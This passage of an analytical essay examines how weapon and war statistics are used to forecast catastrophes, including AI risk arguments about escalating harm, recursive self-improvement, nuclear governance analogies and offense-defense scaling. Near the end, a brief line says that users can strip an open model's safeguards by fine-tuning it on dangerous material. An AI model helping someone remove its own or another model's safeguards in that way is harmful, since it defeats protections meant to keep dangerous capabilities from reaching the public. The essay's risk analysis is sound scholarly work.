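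The same arithmetic explains Haldane's mistake about atomic energy. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons. If on average more than one of them splits another atom, the reaction grows without anyone having to aim a particle at each atom. Years of experiments without a self-sustaining reaction could give little idea of what one would do.

An epidemic cannot grow at the same rate for ever, because it runs out of people to infect. If R starts at 2, it falls below 1 once more than half the population is immune. In the simplest models, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and nobody changes their behaviour, an epidemic with an initial R of 2 eventually infects about 80 per cent of the population, whether it starts with 100 people or 1,000. In real epidemics, people stay at home, doctors isolate patients, and vaccines may become available, so R can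 fall below 1 much earlier.

R therefore depends partly on the society under attack. Earlier natural outbreaks of the same disease under similar conditions are usually a better guide to it than the casualties from any other weapon, though even they may mislead if people have since lost their immunity or learned to respond faster. The predicted toll also depends on when the forecaster stops counting. In an American government exercise that Wilson describes, an imagined outbreak in Denver of pneumonic plague, which is contagious, caused at least 3,700 cases and an estimated 950 deaths within a week. If each case was still causing more than one new case at that point, the first week would account for only a small part of the eventual toll.

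The agents that governments have usually considered for war, including anthrax, are not contagious. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that an epidemic might spread too slowly to affect a battle, spread back to the attacker's population, or reach neutral countries and allies, which might then retaliate. These are strong reasons for a state to avoid contagious weapons, though the Office added that a terrorist might not care about these problems.

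## Deadlier weapons and the record of war deaths

War deaths have not risen in proportion to the destructive power of weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about very rapid technological progress, estimates that the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, because countries invented nuclear weapons and then mass-produced them. World War II, the deadliest war of the century, ended just as nuclear weapons appeared.

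The table lists explosives alongside deaths. Its figures for the world wars and the nuclear arsenals come from *The Magnitude of the Nuclear Arms Race*, an article written during the Cold War. The number of deaths after 1945 comes from Times Higher Education, which took it from *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey of armed forces.

| Period | Explosives (millions of tons of TNT) | Deaths (millions) |
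|---|---|---|
| First World War | 1 (used) | 8 |
| Second World War | 3 (used) | 50 |
| 1945–98 | 18,000 (held during the Cold War) | 19 |

In the Second World War, about 17 people died for every ton of explosive. At that rate, 18,000 million tons would kill 300 billion people, about sixty times a world population of 5 billion. The rate doesn't measure how deadly explosives are, because many of the war's 50 million deaths came from hunger, shootings and death camps.

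Adding up yields also exaggerates how much damage the arsenals could do. National Geographic reports a peak of about 70,300 warheads in 1986, which would make the average yield about 256,000 tons. Scaling up the US Strategic Bombing Survey's 2,100 tons for Hiroshima by the two-thirds rule gives:

2,100 × (256,000 / 20,000)^(2/3) ≈ 11,500 tons of ordinary bombs per warhead

For 70,300 warheads, that comes to about 800 million tons, or 270 times the explosives used in the Second World War. Simply adding the yields would give 6,000 times. The lower figure leaves out fire and fallout, and assumes there are enough targets for every warhead. Even so, destructive capacity grew enormously while war deaths fell.

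Wars after 1945 were still very deadly. The MIT Press Reader's *The Mega-Wars That Shaped World History* reports that the number of conflicts starting in each decade rose until the 1980s. It lists more than half a dozen that each killed over a million people, including those in Biafra, Cambodia, Angola and Congo. None involved nuclear weapons. Between 1992 and 2003, as nuclear arsenals shrank, the number of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths fell by 80 per cent.

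### Dupuy's index of lethality

Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel and military historian, found a similar gap on the battlefield. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army by the group he directed, gave each weapon since antiquity a score for the harm it could do in theory. For a gun the score is a product:

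Index = shots per hour × targets per shot × disabling effect × range factor × accuracy × reliability

The range factor is one plus the square root of the range in thousands of yards. The Springfield rifle of 1903 could fire 600 shots an hour at up to 800 yards, so its index is:

600 × 1 × 0.8 × 1.89 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 780

A sword scores 20, an eighteenth-century musket 47, a First World War machine gun about 12,700 and a French 75-millimetre field gun 340,000. A 20-kiloton atomic bomb scores 48.6 million.

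Artillery and bombs score so highly because the study counted targets by dividing the area of each burst by four square feet, as though soldiers stood shoulder to shoulder across all of it. The index thus measures the area A but fixes the density p at a level no army would maintain under shellfire, which is why the study called the scores theoretical.

The study assigned the German V2 rocket a theoretical 70,500 targets per strike, but the British Mission to Japan put its average toll in Britain at 15 deaths. The atomic bomb's index is only 56 times the V2's 861,000, although the Mission expected the bomb to kill about 3,300 times as many people in a British city. Much of this discrepancy arises because the V2's score includes credit for its long range, while the atomic bomb's covers only the blast, not the aircraft that carries it. The index can therefore mislead badly when used to compare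 deaths from two particular weapons.

### Armies that spread out

The study then added up the indices of all the weapons in a typical force of 100,000 soldiers and compared the total with the area the force occupied.

| War | Index of the force (millions) | Area (square miles) | Soldiers per square mile | Index per square mile (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 5.5 | 8 | 12,500 | 0.7 |
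| American Civil War | 14.3 | 10.3 | 9,700 | 1.4 |
| First World War | 232.8 | 140 | 710 | 1.7 |
| Second World War | 1,280.5 | 1,727 | 58 | 0.7 |

From the Napoleonic Wars to the Second World War, the index grew 233-fold and the area 216-fold, so armies had almost cancelled the improvement in weapons by spreading out. They were slower to adapt in the two wars in between, when the index per square mile was about twice as high. Dupuy's group thought this helped to explain the heavy casualties and stalemates of those wars. It found that armies usually needed about twenty years to learn how to use a new weapon and how to survive it.

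The number of people an atomic bomb threatens therefore depends on how densely they are gathered. The bomb at Hiroshima destroyed 4.7 square miles. At the densities in the table, that area would contain about 59,000 of Napoleon's soldiers but about 270 soldiers of the Second World War. In Hiroshima, with 35,000 people per square mile, it contained about 160,000 people. Commanders can order soldiers to spread out, but a city can only evacuate its residents, leaving its factories and homes in place.

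There is also a limit to how far armies can spread out. The study recommended that a force occupy at least one square mile for every million points of its index, yet stay close enough for reserves to reach any part of it within about four hours. A Second World War corps with a hundred 20,000-ton atomic weapons would have an index of about 6,100 million, so it would need about 6,100 square miles, more than three times the area in the table. The study suggested that nuclear forces might have to disperse so widely that they could no longer fight effectively.

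Casualties in battle mostly fell while weapons improved. The study gave these average shares of each army killed and wounded, drawn from the work of the statistician Gaston Bodart:

| Period | Victors | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–48 | 15% | 30% |
| Wars of Louis XIV, 1648–1715 | 11% | 23% |
| Wars of Frederick the Great, 1740–79 | 11% | 17% |
| Wars of the French Revolution, 1789–1804 | 9% | 16% |
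| Napoleonic Wars, 1805–15 | 15% | 20% |

The rise under Napoleon fits the theory, because he attacked in dense columns. The Dupuy Institute, which continues Dupuy's research, quotes his later finding that loss rates in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war were close to those in intense battles of the Second World War, and that both were lower than those in the First World War. Dupuy concluded that as weapons became more lethal, the casualties they caused had fallen or stayed about the same.

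### Criticisms of Dupuy's finding

Christopher Lawrence, the president of the institute, tested the theory on a database of 605 engagements in *The Effects of Dispersion on Combat* (2017). He confirmed a clear fall in daily percentage losses after the Napoleonic Wars but found them roughly level from the 1600s to the 1800s, when Dupuy had seen a decline. Armies in the American Civil War packed about as many men into each kilometre of front as armies had under Napoleon. Their daily losses were lower even though soldiers now had accurate rifled muskets, so something other than wider spacing must have protected them.

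Lawrence suggested counting longer fighting distances and better use of cover as well as dispersion, since all three lower the chance of a hit. But when he tried to fit a formula linking historical dispersion to casualties, he found no correlation, and he knew of nobody else who had. He thought a relationship might still appear if researchers measured lethality and cover properly. He measured density along the front because nobody could say reliably how deep a unit's position was, so his test does not directly check the areas that Dupuy used.

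The comparison depends heavily on those areas. In *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare* (1980), Dupuy put the area occupied by the Second World War force at 2,750 square kilometres (about 1,060 square miles), nearly 40 per cent less than his 1964 figure. This raises the index per square mile from 0.7 million to 1.2 million, which no longer closely matches the value for the Napoleonic Wars. The broad conclusion that armies spread out enormously still holds.

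The choice of days matters too. The 1964 study gave losses of 20.5 per cent in the First World War and 18 per cent in the Second for single days of intense fighting, which are no lower than many of the older figures. It warned that it could not be sure the numbers were comparable. A battle before 1900 usually lasted one to three days, whereas later ones could go on for months along a continuous front. An army that loses 15 per cent of its men in a one-day battle suffers less than one that loses 1 per cent a day for thirty days, since the second loses about 26 per cent:

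1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26

Lower daily losses are therefore compatible with deadlier wars. The twentieth century's armies were also far larger, and battle statistics omit civilians.

Dupuy's theory is most useful as a warning against extending only one of two linked trends. The Dupuy Institute's *Dispersion versus Lethality* objects to a US Army Research Laboratory forecast because it projects the growth of firepower without the growth of dispersion. A forecaster who does this assumes that the enemy will not adapt. The opposite mistake is to assume that people will always adapt. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization rejected that argument in 1964. It noted that a medieval pope had condemned the crossbow and that people had later expected the machine gun to make war impossible, but it found no law of history guaranteeing a defence against nuclear weapons.

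### The size of wars

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson made the first large statistical study of how many people wars kill. His *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (1960), published after his death, covers conflicts between about 1820 and 1950, from murders to world wars. He gave each a magnitude equal to the base-10 logarithm of its death toll, so a war that killed 1,000 people has magnitude 3 and one that killed 10 million has magnitude 7. Only the two world wars reached magnitude 7, and they accounted for about 60 per cent of the deaths in his record. Wars began at irregular intervals, much as they would if the chance of a new war were the same every year.

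Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, applied newer methods to 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. He found that the larger ones, those with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, fit a power law, in which the chance that a war kills more than x people is:

P(more than x) = (x / 7,000)^(−0.53)

Multiplying x by ten multiplies this chance by 10^(−0.53), or about 0.3. So a war that has killed 10,000 people has about a 30 per cent chance of killing 100,000, and one that has killed a million has the same chance of killing 10 million, which means there is no typical size at which wars stop. The formula predicts that about one in sixty of the larger wars should kill as many soldiers as the Second World War did. There were about fifty wars in that group, so one war of that size is close to the prediction.

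With an exponent this low, the average death toll of a war depends mainly on the largest war possible. If no war could kill more than 17 million people, about the number of soldiers who died in the Second World War, the formula gives an average of about 300,000 deaths. If a war could kill all 8 billion people now alive, and the formula held up to that size, the average would be about 5.6 million. Nobody can check whether it does, since no war has come near that size. Growing destructive capacity could therefore greatly raise the expected death toll without any visible change in the record of wars so far.

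### Has war declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that war deaths have fallen as a share of the population. By his figures, battle deaths fell from almost 300 per 100,000 people a year during the Second World War to almost 30 during the Korean War, and to less than one in the early twenty-first century. He attributed the decline to several causes, including trade, democracy and changing attitudes to violence.

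Dividing by population also changes how the twentieth century compares with earlier ones. The traditional toll of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 36 million. Pinker scaled this to the population of the mid-twentieth century and got 429 million, while the Second World War dropped from first to ninth on his list. But the 36 million is the fall in the number of people the Chinese census counted, and many of the missing people may have fled or gone unrecorded. Pinker acknowledged that the number was controversial, and scaling it multiplied any error by twelve.

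The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb objected that averages from a heavy-tailed record are unreliable. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), they analyzed conflicts from the last 2,000 years. They capped a war's possible deaths at the world population and tested how much errors in the old figures would affect the result. Their estimate of the average toll was considerably larger than the recorded average, because the record is too short to contain enough of the rarest and largest wars. They found no trend in the time between large conflicts.

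Pinker had discussed heavy tails himself. He replied to Taleb's earlier criticism by saying that he was describing a past decline and had never promised it would continue. That is a fair defence of the description, but it gives less support to anyone who uses the decline to predict that a war on the scale of 1939–45 will not recur.

Clauset calculated that the peace after 1945 would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance. Of the largest quarter of the wars he studied, 19 began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years on average, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. If large wars had begun at a constant rate throughout, about 8.5 would be expected in those last 64 years, and there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of five or fewer. Clauset also simulated many such histories using the sizes and timing of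 real wars, and the quiet after 1945 was not unusual in them.

War may still have changed after 1945, because large wars are so rare that even a real improvement would take many decades to show up clearly. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*, modelled the full range of war sizes instead of only the largest wars, and found evidence of a change for the better, most likely around 1950. The two studies used almost the same data, so the disagreement is mainly about what counts as a change and how much evidence it takes to show one.

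Death rates from war depend on both how often states fight and how far the fighting escalates, and the political scientist Bear Braumoeller examined the two separately. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he found that states used force against each other less often after the Cold War ended, but saw no general decline before that. He found no evidence that wars had become less deadly once they began. If he is right, the peace since the Cold War comes from fewer conflicts starting, and those that do start are as dangerous as before.

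War deaths have risen from the low point that Pinker described. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (2025), in *Conflict Trends*, counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in data going back to 1946, and about 129,000 battle deaths. That is about 1.6 deaths per 100,000 people, which is higher than in the early 2000s but a tiny fraction of the rate in the Second World War. Several more years like 2024 would do little to settle the dispute, which is about wars a hundred times as large.

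### Why has nobody used nuclear weapons since 1945?

All of these records describe wars fought without nuclear weapons, apart from two bombs in 1945. According to The Dupuy Institute, Dupuy held that new weapons do not change war until armies have built new tactics around them, with strategic nuclear weapons as the one exception. Whether the peace will last depends partly on why governments have not used nuclear weapons since 1945.

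Deterrence is the most common explanation. A government that expects nuclear retaliation has a reason not to attack, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly despite decades of hostility. But this is only one rivalry, and the historical record cannot show what the two countries would have done without nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks the memory of the Second World War would have kept them at peace anyway.

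Deterrence is a less convincing explanation for not using nuclear weapons where the enemy had none. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, without using them. Fear of the other superpower may have played some part in these decisions, but it explains little about the Falklands in 1982, when Argentina seized the islands from Britain, a nuclear power, evidently without expecting a nuclear reply. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) argued that American leaders increasingly saw nuclear weapons as unacceptable, even when they might have been useful. Military doubts also discouraged their use, since there were often few suitable targets, and leaders worried about setting a precedent.

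The public may not share the taboo. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans to imagine a war in which invading Iran would kill 20,000 American soldiers. About 60 per cent approved of ending the war with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city instead, even if it killed 2 million civilians. The case was imaginary, and a real president would also have to consider advisers, allies and enemies. Still, like American soldiers' views on gas in 1944, the answers suggest that restraint depends more on leaders and circumstances than on general revulsion.

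Some of the restraint was luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believed that war had begun, and the officer Vasili Arkhipov argued against firing a nuclear torpedo. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes this episode and quotes Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, who thought a decision within 24 hours would have carried "far more risks". The crisis lasted thirteen days, and it ended peacefully partly because the leaders had that much time.

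Such incidents are hard to turn into a probability. An averted launch shows that there was danger, but also that a safeguard or one person's judgement stopped it. If Arkhipov had agreed with his captain, the torpedo might have led to a general war or frightened both sides into a ceasefire. The three explanations also overlap, because deterrence and the taboo gave officers a reason to hesitate, and it was a matter of luck which officers were on duty.

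### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

The period without nuclear use can limit how high the risk has been, whatever the reason for it. Suppose that the chance of use is the same number p every year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of 81 years in a row without use is then (1 − p)^81. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

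(1 − p)^81 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6 per cent

A common shortcut is to divide three by the number of years, which gives 3 / 81, or about 3.7 per cent. The next table shows what different yearly risks would imply.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of use in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 2% | 19% | 64% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 85% |
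| 10% | 0.02% | 99% |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, but it barely distinguishes 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent. That difference is large over fifty years, when a constant yearly risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to about 5 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. The record also gives only an upper bound on the risk, which could be far lower.

The risk has certainly varied. It was presumably much higher in October 1962 than in a quiet year, and it changes as more countries acquire weapons or as relations between them worsen. The calculation therefore limits approximately the average risk over the 81 years. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the missile crisis at between one in three and even. A chance of one in three in 1962 would be consistent with a low risk in most other years. The bound on past risk applies to the future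 only if conditions stay broadly similar, and the calculation doesn't show whether next year will resemble 1962 or a quiet year.

The bound applies only to how often nuclear weapons are used, not to how many people would die. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, so there are no death tolls to average. One use might be a single bomb at sea or thousands of warheads on cities. In the smallest and largest wars that Xia and colleagues modelled, 27 million and 360 million people die directly. If the yearly risk of such a war were 1 per cent, expected direct deaths would be 270,000 a year for the smallest and 3.6 million for the largest, not counting famine. Both figures are higher than the number of battle deaths in 2024. Averaging only the deaths of the last 81 years would put expected deaths from nuclear war at zero.

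### Outcomes that survivors cannot observe

A war that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so no historical record can include one, however likely such a war was. Richardson's and Clauset's records therefore contain only wars that left survivors.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people underestimate the risk of the worst catastrophes because nobody would be left to observe them. Suppose someone in 1945 thought the yearly risk of a war with no survivors was equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent. The chance of surviving 81 years is 92 per cent at the lower risk and 1.6 per cent at the higher. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent. If it does not count, because nobody could have observed anything else, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

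Teruji Thomas disputed the second answer in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that estimates of risk are not biased in this way by the fact that people cannot observe their own extinction. His view seems right for the person in 1945, who could have predicted that survival was much more likely if the risk was low, and so learned something by surviving. The question is harder for people born later, who would never have existed if the war had happened. Philosophers disagree about what such people may infer from their own existence.

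The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for events that would certainly kill everyone. Even the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled would probably leave more than a billion people alive. Those survivors would know about the war, so the absence of such wars from the record is evidence that they have not been very frequent.

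## Weapon history in arguments about artificial intelligence

No war has caused human extinction, and artificial intelligence (AI) has not yet caused a catastrophe. People who forecast what AI might do therefore draw on the history of older technologies, and they reach opposite conclusions. Some argue that each generation of weapons has been more destructive than the last and that AI will continue the pattern. Others cite electricity and the internet as evidence that societies absorb powerful technologies slowly and learn to manage them.

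### From a rock to everyone

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of AI risks, Grey and Segerie (2025) put the argument from growing harm in its simplest form. They ask how many people one person could harm with the most powerful tool of each period, and cite the June 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that it does, against the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the recording, places the survey's examples in Tegmark's opening statement.

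| Tool | People one person could harm | Increase on the previous row | Basis of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Stone Age | 5 | – | Illustration |
| Bomb, a few hundred years ago | 100 | 20 times | Illustration |
| Nuclear weapon, 1945 | 250,000 | 2,500 times | Close to real casualties |
| Nuclear winter today | almost 5 billion | 20,000 times | Computer models |
| Transformative AI | everyone | 1.6 times | Assumption |

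Only the 1945 figure resembles a count of actual harm. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the two atomic bombs killed or injured between 215,000 and 230,000 people. The nuclear winter figure is close to the 5.3 billion people who run out of food in the largest war that Xia and colleagues simulated. Grey and Segerie introduce the last figure with "if we assume", so it is a premise of the argument, not a conclusion drawn from the earlier figures.

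Nuclear winter is also not a new weapon. The simulated war left about 1.2 million people hungry for each of its 4,400 warheads, five times the 1945 figure. Nearly all the rest of the 20,000-fold increase comes from counting thousands of weapons instead of one.

In the series, one person causes harm that only states have been able to cause. The atomic bomb required a vast government project, a bomber crew and a president's authority, and a full nuclear war would require at least two governments. Private attackers have done far less. The hijackers of September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, and the anthrax letters of the same autumn killed no more people than the series lists for a rock. Grey and Segerie argue that AI could narrow this gap by letting one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts. That change would be very important, but it would be a new fact about AI, and the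 progression from rocks to warheads is not evidence for it.

The list also omits poison gas, although a lawyer in 1928 thought 42 tons of it could kill everyone in London. A series that included every weapon people once expected to be the worst would not rise so steadily.

The remaining claim is about destructive capacity, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes it more carefully. It treats the ten-thousandfold growth in explosive power as a sign of how far capacity can rise within a lifetime. It then lists ways rapid technological progress might cause a similar rise, including engineered pathogens, huge drone armies and much larger nuclear arsenals. It considers a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely even if countries fired all of today's arsenals, which contradicts the fourth row of the table. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also starts from nuclear weapons. It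 argues that destructive potential grows with the power of technology, credits luck with preventing nuclear war, and expects AI to become about as destructive as nuclear weapons.

Arguments about artificial intelligence that draw on weapon history give a good reason not to assume that the worst harm so far is the worst possible. They are much weaker as forecasts of deaths, because destructive capacity grew enormously after 1945 while war deaths fell.

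### The argument from continuity

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, groups AI with electricity and the internet rather than with weapons. In their usage, a "normal" technology can still be important. They argue against treating AI as a potentially superintelligent entity that needs rules unlike those for any other technology.

Their forecast depends on the time between a discovery and its effects. In slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are an invention, and a programming tool built on one is an innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use the tool to make simple apps, and goes further as people and organisations change how they work. Narayanan describes a large gap between models and products,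 and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. He concludes that the effects of advanced AI will unfold slowly even if they are transformative, according to the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk he gave, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned buildings and work around many small motors. If AI spreads in the same way, governments and companies will have time to notice problems and correct them.

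This forecast is reasonable for the average user, but a forecast of harm has to consider the fastest user. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, but a criminal can use that system against the hospital without committee approval or a training budget. Slow diffusion therefore limits a technology's benefits more reliably than it limits attacks.

Attackers face some of the same obstacles, however, because they must turn a model's answers into something that works. This may be quick for a fraudulent email and very slow for a disease. How well the continuity argument applies to harm depends on how much physical work, skill and organisation the attack requires.

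The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move from gradual impact, to continuity with past technologies, to the conclusion that AI is normal, and that the first claim does not establish the others. The objection is sound. Nuclear energy also has a long record of slow commercial adoption, but that record would not have helped anyone forecast Hiroshima. According to Grace, scientists went from discovering fission in 1938 to a nuclear explosion in less than seven years.

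*AI is Not Normal Technology* differs from Narayanan and Kapoor more on how to classify AI than on what to do next. Its author thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether AI will make the labour market unrecognisable by 2035. The author also suspects that some of their policies are correct for the opposite reason to theirs: AI is not normal, so it is more important not to slow down defensive uses while adversaries develop offensive ones. The post lists those policies as reducing uncertainty, making society more resilient, and avoiding drastic measures that would do harm if AI turned out to be normal.

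LeCun made a related argument in the Munk Debate. According to Video Highlight's summary, he compared safe AI to the turbojet, which engineers made reliable through decades of work, and expected developers to start with systems of limited intelligence and check each one before building a smarter one. Tegmark answered that repeated correction works for less powerful technologies but not for superhuman intelligence. They disagree about how much damage a single failure could do. Airlines could learn from crashes because engineers, passengers and other aircraft remained to benefit from the lessons. If one AI failure could be irreversible, the history of jet engines would be the wrong guide, but we cannot infer from the history of weapons that such a failure is likely.

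### The bomb and the pile

Nuclear history also appears in arguments about how suddenly AI might improve. Grace pointed out in 2015 that people had confused two separate events. One was the jump in the power of explosives after 1940, which AI Impacts measured. The other happens inside a single nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and other material in which atoms split.

Adding uranium to a nuclear pile changes very little at first. Past critical mass, each fission causes more than one other on average, and the chain reaction grows much faster than people built the pile. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have suggested that AI might behave similarly. Improvements to an AI system would matter little until it became good enough to improve itself, after which each improvement would lead to the next, a process called recursive self-improvement.

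The argument about AI therefore has to rest on the stockpile of weapons rather than on the jump in explosive power. That jump came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and Grace saw no obvious counterpart to it in AI.

She also considered critical mass as an explanation for the discontinuity, but it can explain only a tiny part. A bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium to explode at all, which may be why nobody saw weak nuclear bombs. However, nobody knew that concentrating uranium was important until after 1938. Even if nuclear weapons had grown stronger gradually from then until 1945, explosives would still have advanced each year by about as much as they had previously advanced in a thousand years.

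The speed of the change in 1945 is therefore no evidence that AI will change as abruptly. Nor is the comparison with a nuclear pile, which only describes what would happen if each improvement in AI led to enough further improvement. Physicists could calculate how many neutrons each split atom released and how many would escape. A forecaster would need an equivalent figure for how much further progress each improvement in AI makes possible, given limits on computing power, data and experiments. Crossing the threshold for a self-sustaining process also doesn't determine what happens next. The first pile became self-sustaining in Chicago in December 1942, and its operators shut it down with control rods after a few minutes.

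### Lessons from one precedent

Much of the academic literature draws on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and only indirectly for forecasts of harm. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons. They deal with the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions, or domestic safety rules.

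The works that compare AI to nuclear weapons justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and matter greatly to powerful states. They often also cite the scale of possible harm. Using the comparison as evidence that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons is then circular, because the danger was one of the reasons for making the comparison.

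Hatz also lists large differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, inspectors would find it hard to detect, and experts disagree about its risks, whereas few disagreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima. She argues that the analogy can still be useful. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts such as deterrence, which one proposal adapts by suggesting that rival states could threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Nuclear history also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. It collapsed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. But because governments once seriously discussed such a plan, ambitious proposals for AI are easier to discuss.

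This defence is convincing for the purposes she names, since a failed treaty can be instructive even if AI is nothing like uranium. The number of works is weaker support for the analogy, because Hatz selected only those that drew lessons from nuclear history, which would mostly exclude writers who found no useful lessons there.

Several of the works acknowledge the problem of having a single precedent. Governments have avoided nuclear war since 1945, but one case cannot show which of the possible reasons mattered most, nor which would carry over to AI. The rule that turned 81 years without nuclear use into an upper bound on the yearly risk gives almost nothing here. If each new technology of this kind had the same chance p of ending in global catastrophe, one success would rule out, at the 95 per cent level, only values of p above 95 per cent:

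(1 − p)^1 = 0.05, so p = 0.95

The single precedent, nuclear weapons, also involves several kinds of danger. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, argues that AI resembles nuclear winter more than a nuclear attack, because harms such as disinformation, polarisation and distrust may spread through connected systems in complicated ways. This comparison usefully corrects the picture of a single sudden disaster, but it is a poor basis for numerical estimates. Researchers disagree widely about the soot from even a small nuclear war, and they have no comparable model for the spread of distrust.

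### When attack and defence both grow

None of these precedents shows how much people could do to protect themselves, and a tool that strengthens attackers may also strengthen defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides invest more. Their clearest example is the search for zero days, which are software flaws known to an attacker but not to the software's makers.

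Suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender repairs what it finds. The expected number of flaws left for the attacker, Z, is the number the attacker found multiplied by the share the defender missed:

Z = A × (1 − D / N)

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the result rises and then falls.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws left for the attacker |
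|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each do a little searching for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort helps the attacker. As both search more thoroughly, the defender eventually finds nearly everything the attacker does. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that ground invasions can follow the same pattern. Small armies leave gaps that an invader can exploit by concentrating its forces, but large armies can hold the whole front. The pattern appears if the defender wins wherever both sides make their greatest effort and can eventually cover every point of attack.

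Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors get in each other's way before they can surround the target completely. If each interceptor has the same chance of success and both sides double their numbers, twice as many missiles get through. At the interception rate the British achieved against flying bombs on 28 August 1944, an attack ten times as large against ten times the defences would have put 40 bombs on London instead of four. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might fill the air around a target well enough for the defence to catch up, but are far from certain.

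The model suggests that AI that searches for software flaws would bring a dangerous early period followed by a safer one. But it assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that defenders gain the long-run advantage only if they find most flaws faster than new ones appear. They also consider that defenders could benefit sooner if both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws. For these reasons they call the short-term effect ambiguous.

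*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes that the favourable result also depends on companies investing in security. In the example with ten flaws, if the attacker finds eight and a slow organisation repairs only three, 5.6 usable flaws remain, compared with 1.6 if it had kept up. A small company or a hospital with old equipment could therefore become less safe in the same year that a large technology company becomes safer.

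Finally, the model counts successful attacks but doesn't measure the harm each one does. If a large system has 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds 99 per cent of them, the attacker will, on average, find about ten that the defender missed. Ten such flaws may be tolerable in a photo-sharing site but not in a power grid.

Biology may favour attackers for longer. Grey and Segerie cite estimates that developing a new virus might cost about $100,000 and a vaccine over $1 billion. The 10,000-fold ratio overstates the attacker's advantage, since a rich country can easily pay $1 billion to stop a pandemic and may use the same vaccine factory against the next one. The more serious problem is that a vaccine takes time to develop, test and distribute while people are already infected. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a related example in which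 even a very good protein-prediction system might fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one, so leading laboratories could not rely on staying ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study that found biology currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage, but treats the general question of how to steer the balance between attack and defence as open.

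### Copies and access

Copying a trained AI model takes minutes, whereas the US nuclear stockpile took years to grow because every bomb needed scarce material and factories. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that this difference is one of the main reasons the nuclear comparison fails. Other countries can notice a shipment of centrifuges, they argue, but very little can stop a model from spreading once a developer has released it openly. Users can also remove its safeguards cheaply by training it further on dangerous material.

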